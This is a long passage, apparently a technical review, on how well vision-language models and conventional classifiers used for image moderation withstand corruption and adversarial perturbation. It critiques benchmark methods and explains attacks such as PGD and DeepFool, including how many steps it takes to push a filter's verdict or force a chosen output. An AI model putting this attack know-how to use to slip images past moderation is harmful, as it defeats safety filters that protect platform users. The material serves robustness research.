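The model's behaviour is identical in both rows, but its measured loss is more than three times as large in the second. The noisy figures are hypothetical, and counting every undecided reply as an error is harsh. A service might instead send those images to a human reviewer, which would make the undecided share the most useful number. Under the heaviest noise, people would have to review a third of the images. Baia and colleagues conclude from the undecided counts that Phi-3.5-Vision is more sensitive than its accuracy suggests.

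### A wider range of damage

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested far more kinds of damage on newer models. It gave 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families multiple-choice questions about images. Its 133 settings consist of 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each, plus seven changes that are either applied or not, such as mirroring. The main averages cover nine of the models and leave out two versions of Qwen that reason at length before answering.

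MMBench is the more useful of the two question sets because its questions depend heavily on the image. Removing the image lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, compared with 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, exam-style questions. The figures below are for a sample of 869 MMBench questions.

| Change | Average accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the image sixfold | 30.7 (at most 33.9) |
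| Strong elastic warping | 25.3 (at most 28.8) |
| Turning the image upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 |
| Converting to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Darkening to a tenth of the original brightness | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression at quality 20 | 0.3 for Qwen, 0.6 for InternVL |

Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. At its mild setting a person would have little trouble with the picture, but it did about five times as much harm as darkening that leaves the image almost black. (The breakdown by family gives the Qwen models a loss of 4.0 points from darkening, which is hard to square with an average of 1.6. Even 4.0 is well below the 7.0 points that those models lost to mild glass blur.)

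Stronger damage doesn't always lower scores more. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points with mild glass blur, 5.6 with medium and 4.1 with strong. On MMBench, the loss did not rise steadily with strength in about 30% of the model and damage combinations. Testing only the strongest setting therefore doesn't show that milder ones are safe. Still, between 64% and 91% of the mild settings, depending on the model, lowered scores by no more than one point.

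Saxena and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how these models process images. The models' encoders cut a picture into small square patches and turn each patch into features. Darkening leaves the pattern inside a patch mostly intact, while blur, warping and resampling rearrange it. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and it doesn't easily explain their largest result. Enlarging an image should discard nothing, yet it did several times more harm than shrinking one to 15% of its size. Shrinking lowered the Qwen models' scores by 4.9 points and the InternVL models' by 9.7. The way the models handle very large inputs may be responsible for the greater harm from enlarging.

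Reasoning before answering did not help with enlarged images. The two reasoning versions of Qwen lost 29.5 and 30.8 points on them, about the same as the ordinary versions.

A drop in accuracy also understates how many answers change, because damage turns some wrong answers into right ones:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = \text{share turned from right to wrong} - \text{share turned from wrong to right}$$

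JPEG compression at quality 20 made between 0.8% and 4.3% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model, even where the net fall in accuracy was under one percentage point. A platform could therefore remove one copy of a picture and leave up a recompressed copy. Baia and colleagues point out that recall on private images can also stay the same when individual answers change, because opposite changes can cancel out.

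### What carries over to moderation

None of the questions in VLM-RobustBench are about whether an image breaks a content policy. However, Weng and colleagues tested five of its nine models on UnsafeBench, and those models use the same image encoder for both tasks. If resampling destroys information that a model needs, rewording the policy won't restore it.

The JPEG result is the safest to apply to moderation, because Baia and colleagues found much the same with older models on a task closer to moderation. The resizing result also matters, because platforms resize nearly every image. A sixfold enlargement is extreme, but even with a 1.5-fold enlargement, the Qwen models lost 2.3 points and the InternVL models lost 3.8.

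The size of the losses is much less likely to carry over to moderation, where they could be larger or smaller. Moderation often requires only the gist of a picture, so a model could probably still recognize nudity in an image too blurred for questions about small details, though it might miss a swastika in a tattoo. The wording of the multiple-choice questions also helped the models, which answered about 41% of the MMBench questions correctly with no image at all. A policy question about an uncaptioned picture offers no such clues. An operator would have to measure the loss on its own images, using the resizing steps in its own system.

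### Why surviving slight noise proves little

UnsafeBench includes one test of how random noise affects the classification of images labelled under a moderation policy. For each classifier, Qu and colleagues drew three samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly, added Gaussian noise limited to 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and measured the share it still classified correctly.

| | Web images | AI-generated images |
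|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.959 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Five conventional classifiers | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.999 to 1.000 |

These high scores are for small changes to the images. A change of 0.01 is only about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, whereas Baia and colleagues went up to a standard deviation 40 times as large. Every score also starts from 1, because the researchers excluded the images that a classifier had got wrong before they were changed. LLaVA's 0.945 therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on UnsafeBench as a whole, which was poor.

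Random noise is also an easy test because most of it cancels out. For a small change, a classifier's score moves by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value and $w_i$ is how strongly the score responds to it. Suppose that all $n$ values matter equally, with $|w_i| = w$, and that each changes by $\varepsilon$. If every change pushes the score the same way, the total is $n\varepsilon w$. If the directions are random, the typical total is only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. An image 336 pixels wide and high, with three colour channels, has $n = 338{,}688$ values, and the square root of that is about 582. Random noise then typically moves the score about 1/582 as far as the worst possible change of the same size. This is why classifiers that ignored the noise almost completely could still fail badly when Qu and colleagues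 computed the changes to mislead them.

Even LLaVA's score, the lowest in the table, is hard to interpret. A generative model can word its reply differently from one run to the next, so the noise may not have caused all of the 5% of answers that changed.

Heavy noise, however, can greatly reduce accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (Chandhok and Tandon, 2024), a small university course project, tested zero-shot models on photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object. One version of CLIP fell from 94.2% accuracy to 87.6% under moderate Gaussian noise and to 36.3% under the heaviest. Another version, whose image encoder is an older kind of network, fell from 85.0% to 5.8%, about what guessing would give. BLIP2, which was trained to write captions and match images with text, fell only from 81.0% to 67.0%. The type of damage mattered here too, since the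 first version of CLIP still scored 82.5% in the heaviest artificial fog.

The task may partly explain why LLaVA stayed steady under heavy noise in the privacy study even though its encoder comes from CLIP. Accuracy can fall much further when a model chooses between 20 objects than when it chooses between "private" and "public", where guessing alone gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Oil paintings and grids

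Restyling changes how a picture looks while keeping what it shows. Qu and colleagues became interested in this when they grouped the sexual images that three conventional classifiers had misclassified. Many of the AI-generated images that the classifiers missed showed nudity in an artistic style, and others were grids of four or nine smaller pictures.

To test whether style and layout were responsible, the researchers sampled 40 realistic unsafe photographs, half sexual and half violent, that the relevant classifiers had identified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, and also arranged each into 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids, making nine variations per photograph. They checked the results by hand and discarded those whose content had changed, leaving 17 originals and 153 variations.

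The accuracy of all three classifiers (NudeNet, the LAION NSFW detector and Q16) generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids grew finer. This steady trend is the best evidence that the changes caused the errors. But each classifier had classified all of its originals correctly, so its accuracy could only fall. With at most 17 originals per classifier, a single image also changes accuracy by about six percentage points or more.

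The classifiers may also have failed on the grids simply because each copy of the picture was small, rather than because of the layout. In a 4×4 grid, each copy is a quarter of its original width, so a classifier that takes images 224 pixels wide, a common size for CLIP, gets only 56 pixels across each copy. If size is the cause, a single thumbnail would produce the same errors.

The three classifiers in the case study were trained only on real photographs, which probably explains much of their trouble with paintings. The case study included no vision-language models, but LLaVA's overall results on UnsafeBench show no sign of this weakness. LLaVA scored higher on AI-generated images than on web images, though partly because more of the generated images were unsafe.

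### Memes and text

Text inside a picture can also mislead a model, even when no one has computed a change to the image. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested image classifiers on photographs of objects labelled with the wrong name, for example on a printed or handwritten sticker. CLIP's accuracy dropped substantially, while SigLIP2, a newer contrastive model, did best in nearly all of their tests. They tested object naming, so it remains an open question whether a harmless caption can disguise an unsafe picture in the same way. Memes would be the obvious images to test, since nearly all of them contain text.

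There is some evidence on how ordinary noise affects the moderation of memes. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, fine-tuned a small model, SmolVLM-2B, to detect hateful memes and then added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. They measured the loss relative to the model's performance $P$ on clean images:

$$\Delta P = \frac{P_{\text{corrupted}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

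The researchers trained 11 versions of the model, adding written descriptions of the images to between 0% and 100% of the training examples. This was meant to make the model more reliable on damaged images by training it to get the same information from both words and pixels. Performance under noise tended to become slightly more stable as the share of described images rose, but the version with descriptions for every example did much worse than the rest.

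Ryan and colleagues call that last result catastrophic and give its $\Delta P$ as about −4.07. This must be a percentage, since performance can't fall by more than 100%. A relative loss of 4% is modest, which suggests that noisy pixels are a fairly minor problem for a fine-tuned meme classifier, at least at the strengths they used.

Their measure can also make a weaker model look better than a stronger one. On GQA, a set of general questions about images, one version of LLaVA-OneVision-4B improved by 9.2% under the heaviest noise, from 28.6 to about 31. The version trained without descriptions lost 0.7%, falling from 33.3 to about 33, but still scored higher.

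Errors in text reduced performance far more than damage to images did. On the same questions, the mildest random typing errors cut the performance of the LLaVA-OneVision models by 22% to 35%, while the mildest image noise changed it by about 1%. The typing errors were in the question, which a moderation service writes and can keep clean. But the service can't control the text of a post, and users who misspell words to get past a filter may cause more trouble than any amount of image compression.

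## How is resistance to deliberate perturbation measured?

Random noise mostly cancels out, so a classifier that tolerates it may still fail on changes chosen to mislead it. To measure resistance to such changes, researchers limit how far each pixel value may move, search within that limit for a change that misleads the classifier, and count the images it still labels correctly. The score also depends on the quality of the search, because a poor search makes any classifier look more robust than it is.

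### The budget and the worst case

An attack may add any perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, as long as it changes no value by more than the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers write this limit as $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

UnsafeBench uses a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps of 1/255, a change most people would not notice. Older work on small photographs of objects often used about 0.031, or eight steps. For CLIP-type models, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports results at one, two and four steps. Scores at different budgets are not comparable, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more.

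Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as a maximisation problem:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{correct})$. If the worst allowed perturbation doesn't change the model's label for an image, the model is robust on that image at that budget.

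A limit on how much each pixel value can change only roughly captures whether two pictures look the same to a person. A slight rotation changes many pixel values by far more than 0.01, yet people would still see the same picture. Mądry and colleagues think better measures of visual similarity still need to be developed. A good score under this limit is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle rotations, stickers or oil-painting filters.

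### Three ways to search

Qu and colleagues used three standard attacks that all rely on the gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

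The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the worst possible perturbation of that size. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though ε was large, at 0.25. They also trained a network on images with random noise of that size added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

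A deep network is not linear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide a full step away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.004. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 0.504, 0.508 and then 0.510, because 0.512 would exceed the budget. If the gradient changes direction, the value can move back down, which can't happen with FGSM.

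PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, so researchers often restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that a perturbation with a much higher loss might exist that such methods don't find.

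DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Take a classifier with a score $f(x)$ that is positive for one class and negative for the other. DeepFool treats the score as linear near the current image, computes the shortest move that would bring it to zero, makes that move, and repeats until the label changes. When the largest change to any pixel value is what counts, each step has the size

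$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If the score is 2 and that sum is 400 (invented numbers), moving every pixel value by 0.005 should be enough, and the image fails a test with a budget of 0.01. On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, DeepFool typically needed perturbations several times smaller than FGSM did. It takes the nearest-looking route at each step, however, and does not always find the smallest perturbation.

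The preprint by Qu and colleagues gives a different formula for DeepFool, which divides by the largest single value of the gradient instead of the sum. Because an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, this would usually make the steps far too long. The formula may be a misprint. If the code also used it, the budget would cut each step back to ε, and the attack would behave more like a repeated FGSM.

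### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need the gradient, and computing it normally requires access to the model's weights, known as white-box access. An attacker with only query access can submit images and see the answers, sometimes with probabilities. This attacker can try many small changes and keep those that help, or compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. A threat model describes what the attacker knows and may do.

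White-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights, are a stricter test than query-only attacks, because an attacker with the weights can also send queries. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker attacks that did not use its own gradients.

The realistic test depends on the service. Anyone can download LLaVA's weights, so a platform that runs LLaVA unmodified should assume that attackers have them. A platform with a private model might assume that attackers know less, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, since a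 model is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Qu and colleagues did not test GPT-4V against their attacks because they had no access to its gradients. The lack of a score is not evidence that GPT-4V is robust, and a query-based attack, which needs no gradients, could have produced a score.

### Attacking a model that writes its answer

An attack that makes a two-label classifier less likely to answer "safe" also makes it more likely to answer "unsafe". A generative model can write many other things. If an attack only makes "the image is safe" less likely, the model may describe the furniture in the image or produce nonsense, and neither is a wrong classification.

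Qu and colleagues therefore gave the attack a target. For an image that the model had correctly called safe, they set "unsafe" as the target output, and the reverse for unsafe images. The attack then minimises the loss on the target:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y_{\text{target}})$$

According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), targeted FGSM differs from untargeted FGSM only in subtracting the gradient step instead of adding it. The attack on a generative model stopped once RoBERTa, the small language model that classifies written replies, assigned the reply to the wrong class. It was limited to 100 steps, as were the attacks on the conventional classifiers.

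This design is sensible, but it makes the two kinds of classifier harder to compare. An attack on a conventional classifier succeeds as soon as the score crosses a threshold, whereas an attack on LLaVA aims for one particular text, even though many other replies, such as "this picture violates the policy", would also be wrong. The attack might miss a perturbation that would have produced one of those replies, so some of a generative model's measured robustness could come from the choice of target. Researchers could measure how much by trying several target wordings for each image and counting the attack as successful if any of them works.

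Measured robustness can also depend on the prompt, because a perturbation computed with one prompt may fail with another. UnsafeBench based its accuracy scores on a vote over three prompts.

### Conditional and overall robust accuracy

Qu and colleagues attacked only images that a classifier had labelled correctly when clean. Their "robust accuracy" is the share of those that stay correct, or conditional robust accuracy. A platform also needs to know the overall robust accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier gets right under attack:

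$$\text{overall} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{conditional robust accuracy}$$

The formula holds because an attacker can leave unchanged any image the classifier already gets wrong. A classifier that is right on 80% of clean images, and stays right on 90% of those under attack, has an overall robust accuracy of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

| Invented classifier | Clean accuracy | Conditional | Overall |
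|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Always answers "unsafe" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A scores higher than B on the conditional measure but lower on the overall one. The third classifier labels every image unsafe, so perturbation can't change its answer and its conditional score is perfect. Its clean accuracy is 0.40 because about 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe. A high conditional score can therefore reflect a strong bias toward one answer. The conditional measure also tests each classifier on a different set of images, and a weak classifier's set may contain mostly easy ones.

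Readers can't calculate overall scores by multiplying the published figures, because UnsafeBench reports F1 for clean images, which is not the proportion of images classified correctly.

Both measures also combine two kinds of failure: safe images labelled unsafe, and unsafe images labelled safe. Someone trying to get a violent picture past a filter benefits only from the second. Suppose a test uses 300 safe images and 200 unsafe ones, all classified correctly when clean, and an attack changes 150 labels. The conditional robust accuracy is 0.70 whether all 150 images were safe, in which case no unsafe image got through, or all 150 were unsafe, in which case three quarters of the unsafe images did. Reporting results separately for each class would distinguish these cases.

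### Why the true figure may be lower

An attack that finds a working perturbation proves the model is vulnerable on that image, but if it finds none, the model may be robust or the attack may have been too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for those images and that perturbation budget. Only a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget works gives a lower bound. Such proofs exist for some models, but in 2020 those models were not yet competitive with ones trained on perturbed images.

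Upper bounds on robustness have often turned out to be far too high. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker. With better attacks, they defeated six of these defences completely and one partially.

One of the six defences altered each image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. Compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change in a pixel doesn't change the rounded number, so the attack couldn't use the gradient to work out which pixels to alter. The defence's developers reported more than 60% accuracy under attack for their strongest versions. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the image had passed through unchanged, averaged it over any random choices, and reduced the accuracy to 0%. A moderation service shouldn't rely on compressing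 uploads for protection.

Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but accuracy also fell to zero once the attack averaged its gradients over many random draws. Generative models that sample their replies add randomness of their own, so a test has to turn sampling off or average over many replies.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench now lists each model's AutoAttack score beside its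 lowest known robust accuracy, since a later attack may still lower the score.

### The minimum and the average

When a study runs several attacks, each gives an upper bound on the model's robustness, and the lowest bound is the most informative. An average can hide it. UnsafeBench reports an average of 0.417 for Q16 on web images, although Q16 scores only 0.002 under PGD. That average covers four perturbations, including Gaussian noise, which most classifiers withstand and which therefore raises their averages by about 0.25.

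Taking the worst result for each image is better still. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 8 (again, invented). Both attacks score 0.50, and so does their average. But only images 9 and 10 survive both, so an attacker who can try both leaves the classifier with 0.20. If $c_{a,i}$ is 1 when image $i$ survives attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ images

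$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_a c_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_{a,i}$$

Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side. UnsafeBench publishes a score for each attack, which gives only the right-hand side.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

A very confident model can defeat an attack through arithmetic alone. For a classifier with two labels, let the margin $m$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one. The probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

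$$\nabla_x\big(-\log p\big) = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x m$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks quickly as the model becomes more confident. If an attack instead targets the wrong label, the loss is $-\log p(\text{target})$ and the factor is $1-p(\text{target})$, which equals $p$ when there are only two labels.

| Margin | Factor, untargeted loss | Factor, targeted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
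| 20 | 0.000000002 | almost exactly 1 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so this wouldn't affect them in exact arithmetic. But half precision, a 16-bit number format, has no positive number smaller than about 6×10⁻⁸. At a margin of 20, the factor is about 2×10⁻⁹ and rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixels don't change and the test records the image as robust.

Single precision (32 bits) can store a number that small, but a program that rounds $p$ before subtracting it from 1 still gets zero, because $p$ has rounded to 1. In half precision, the subtraction already gives zero at a margin of about 8.3.

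The targeted loss avoids the problem because its factor is close to 1 for the same confident model and shrinks only as the attack succeeds. In a written reply, the factor applies to each token separately, so the word that decides between "safe" and "unsafe" counts almost fully, while the words the model would have written anyway hardly count. Saturation of this kind therefore doesn't explain the robustness that Qu and colleagues measured for generative models. It could have protected the conventional classifiers but evidently didn't, since PGD brought all five to almost zero.

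For a zero-shot CLIP classifier, the margin grows in proportion to the temperature. The street-fight photograph described earlier has a margin of 2 at a temperature of 100.

Croce and Hein showed this effect on a model that classifies small photographs. The gradient of its original scores was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely worked. When they divided the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change any of the model's decisions, PGD found many more failures.

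Numerical precision also matters in tests of vision-language models. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks in single precision were significantly stronger than those in half precision, and uses single precision throughout. A robustness score is hard to interpret if the number format isn't reported, especially for a large model that normally runs in half precision.

### Signs of a weak test

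Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspicious.

| What the test shows | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | The longer search has probably become stuck |
| Query-only attacks beat white-box attacks | The gradient is misleading |
| An unlimited budget still leaves some images correct | With no limit, any classifier should fail on every image |
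| Random search finds failures that gradient attacks missed | The gradient attack isn't working properly |
| A larger budget doesn't fool more images | The attack isn't using the extra room |

The third check, which sets no limit on how much the image can change, tests the attack rather than the model. With no limit, an attack can turn a violent picture into a photograph of a kitten, for which "safe" is the right answer. If the attack can't get the answer "safe" even then, its failure at a budget of 0.01 is little evidence that the model is robust.

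UnsafeBench passes the first check, because PGD fooled all seven classifiers on more images than FGSM did. The other four checks can't be made from the published scores, because Qu and colleagues used a single budget, no query-based attack and no large random search. PGD may also have missed some failures, because DeepFool fooled both open generative models on more images than PGD did.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a test is sound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which offers a longer checklist, describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them blindly. Athalye and colleagues also want an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final with full knowledge of how it works.

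The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength, even when the limit is 100. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Their version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls. On 43 models, this lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% compared with the best fixed-step version. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores made a bigger difference, lowering the fixed-step result to 50.5%.

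AutoAttack runs the improved PGD with both losses and adds two other methods, one that looks for the smallest perturbation and one that uses only queries. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for any new defence. It can't run unchanged on a classifier with only two scores, "safe" and "unsafe", because its scale-free loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The simplest substitute is to attack the margin between the two scores directly, because the margin's gradient lacks the factor that rounds to zero.

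## How far do zero-shot models fall under deliberate perturbation?

In UnsafeBench's attack test, LLaVA and InstructBLIP were far more robust than the conventional classifiers. When Qu and colleagues attacked web images with PGD, which perturbs an image in many small steps, LLaVA kept 71.2% of its correct labels and InstructBLIP kept 47.2%, while no conventional classifier kept more than 0.2%. But other researchers, using perturbation budgets of about the same size, have left LLaVA and similar models with almost no correct answers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the attacks in UnsafeBench stopped too early.

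### The attack on moderation labels

For each classifier, Qu and colleagues attacked three samples of 500 correctly labelled images with a perturbation budget of 0.01. FGSM took one step, while PGD and DeepFool took up to 100. The table gives the share of web images that each classifier still labelled correctly. It omits GPT-4V because the model's gradients aren't public.

| | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | Q16 | NudeNet |
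|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.945 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.784 | 0.621 | 0.497 | 0.105 |
| PGD | 0.712 | 0.472 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| DeepFool | 0.458 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.092 |
| Published average | 0.725 | 0.563 | 0.417 | 0.299 |
| Lowest score | 0.458 | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The averages include random noise, so they make every classifier look much more robust to deliberate perturbation than it is. LLaVA, for example, averaged 0.725 but scored 0.458 under DeepFool alone.

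Even 0.458 is only an upper limit, because DeepFool and PGD may have changed LLaVA's labels on different images. PGD changed 28.8% of the labels and DeepFool 54.2%. If both attacks used the same samples, between 17% and 46% of the images kept their labels under both. For InstructBLIP, the range is 0% to 16%.

Qu and colleagues attribute the ranking to pretraining. NudeNet, which was trained from scratch, has the lowest average, the CLIP-based classifiers are in the middle, and the generative models, which add a large language model, have the highest. They conclude that adapting large pretrained models can produce a more resilient classifier. But under PGD, where the CLIP-based classifiers scored lowest, all four did as badly as NudeNet. Their advantage appears mainly under FGSM, where they kept between 50% and 71% of their labels and NudeNet kept 11%. CLIP pretraining seems to make a classifier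 harder to fool with a single-step attack but to help little against an attack that can take a hundred steps.

The scores also count false alarms and missed unsafe images together, and LLaVA's samples probably held few unsafe images from some categories. Its F1 on spam and harassment was so low that it must have missed most of the unsafe images in those categories, so the images it classified correctly were mostly safe. LLaVA's robustness could be higher or lower than 0.458 on the violent or sexual images that someone would try to get past it.

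### Signs that PGD stopped early

PGD and DeepFool had the same budget and the same limit of 100 steps, so PGD could have found any perturbation that DeepFool found. A complete PGD search should therefore have fooled LLaVA on at least as many images. PGD did fool the conventional classifiers more often than DeepFool did. The LAION NSFW detector, for example, scored 0.001 under PGD and 0.423 under DeepFool. PGD evidently worked on those classifiers and fell short only on the generative models.

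Going from FGSM's single step to PGD's 100 steps also lowered LLaVA's score by only seven points, from 0.784 to 0.712. That drop is suspiciously small, given that the same change took the MultiHeaded classifier from 0.707 to 0.001.

Attacks that try to make a model write a particular text are known to need many steps. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. They used an improved version of PGD with a budget of one brightness level (1/255), less than half of UnsafeBench's. On 100 photographs, they measured how often they could make the model write an exact sentence and how much they could lower the quality of its captions. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. On a larger sample of unperturbed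 photographs, the model scored 84, while captions shuffled at random between photographs score about 3.

| Steps | Exact sentence produced | Caption score when the aim is only to spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 73.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 38.6 |
| 100 | 12% | 19.4 |
| 500 | 56% | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 7.5 |

A hundred attack steps ruin most captions, but few targeted attacks have succeeded by then. A test that stopped at 100 steps would put the model's robustness to targeted attacks at 88%, when the true figure is at most 17%.

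LLaVA behaves the same way. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaVA-1.5 write six sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 photographs each. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, they succeeded in 59.3% of the 150 attempts using 500 steps and in all of them using 10,000. UnsafeBench uses a slightly larger budget, and its LLaVA also has 7 billion parameters.

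The comparison is imperfect because making a model write a specific sentence is harder than changing its answer from "safe" to "unsafe". Longer sentences are also much harder targets. Schlarmann and Hein's attack, using 500 steps at 1/255, made OpenFlamingo write "Please reset your password" on 52% of photographs but a longer sentence about vaccine side effects on only 4%. A one-word target like "unsafe" should need fewer steps than either, so the 100-step limit in UnsafeBench may have weakened the attack less than these figures suggest. But DeepFool's better results show that PGD missed some failures, because of the step limit or something else in how it was run.

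Long attacks are slow but feasible. In a comparison on samples of 200 images, the method of Schlarmann and Hein took about five hours, or a minute and a half per image. If that run used their usual 500 steps, then 10,000 steps would take about half an hour per image. That would be an obstacle for a researcher with thousands of test images, but only a minor one for someone trying to get a single picture past a filter.

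### Results at similar budgets

Studies with stronger attacks report almost total failure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tasks other than moderation. The CLIP rows are averages over object, scene and texture recognition datasets, 13 in one study and 16 in the other. The remaining rows are for questions about images.

| Study | Model and task | Budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
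| Nie and colleagues | CLIP, 16 datasets | 1/255 | 69.8 | 1.6 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | CLIP, 13 datasets | 2/255 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, general questions | 2/255 | 74.5 | 2.9 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, questions about text in images | 2/255 | 37.1 | 0.5 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | OpenFlamingo, general questions | 2/255 | 48.5 | 1.8 |
| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo, questions needing outside knowledge | 1/255 | 34.7 | 1.9 |

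These are overall robust accuracies, whereas UnsafeBench's are conditional, but the difference has little effect on the comparison. Dividing LLaVA's 2.9% accuracy under attack by its 74.5% on clean images gives a conditional accuracy of about 4%, compared with 45.8% in UnsafeBench under DeepFool.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on which attack a study uses. Nie and colleagues also ran two other attacks from the AutoAttack set on CLIP at 2/255. Accuracy was 27.7% under FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and 26.9% under Square, which uses only queries. Under PGD it was zero. Running only FAB would have suggested that CLIP keeps two fifths of its accuracy. Accuracy under FAB was also exactly 27.7% at twice the perturbation budget, which suggests that the attack wasn't using the increase.

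There is less evidence on newer generative models. Nie and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL-8B, released in 2025, on 300 photographs with an attack that tries to make the model mistake one object for another. Its captions still identified the original object in 28.7% of cases and its answers to questions in 37.9%, compared with 21.3% and 22.6% for LLaVA. Both models had scored 100% on the clean photographs. The newer model is clearly not immune, but the perturbation budget was 16/255, more than six times the 0.01 used in UnsafeBench, so the result doesn't show how the model would do at that smaller budget.

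### Could the task or the answer format explain the gap?

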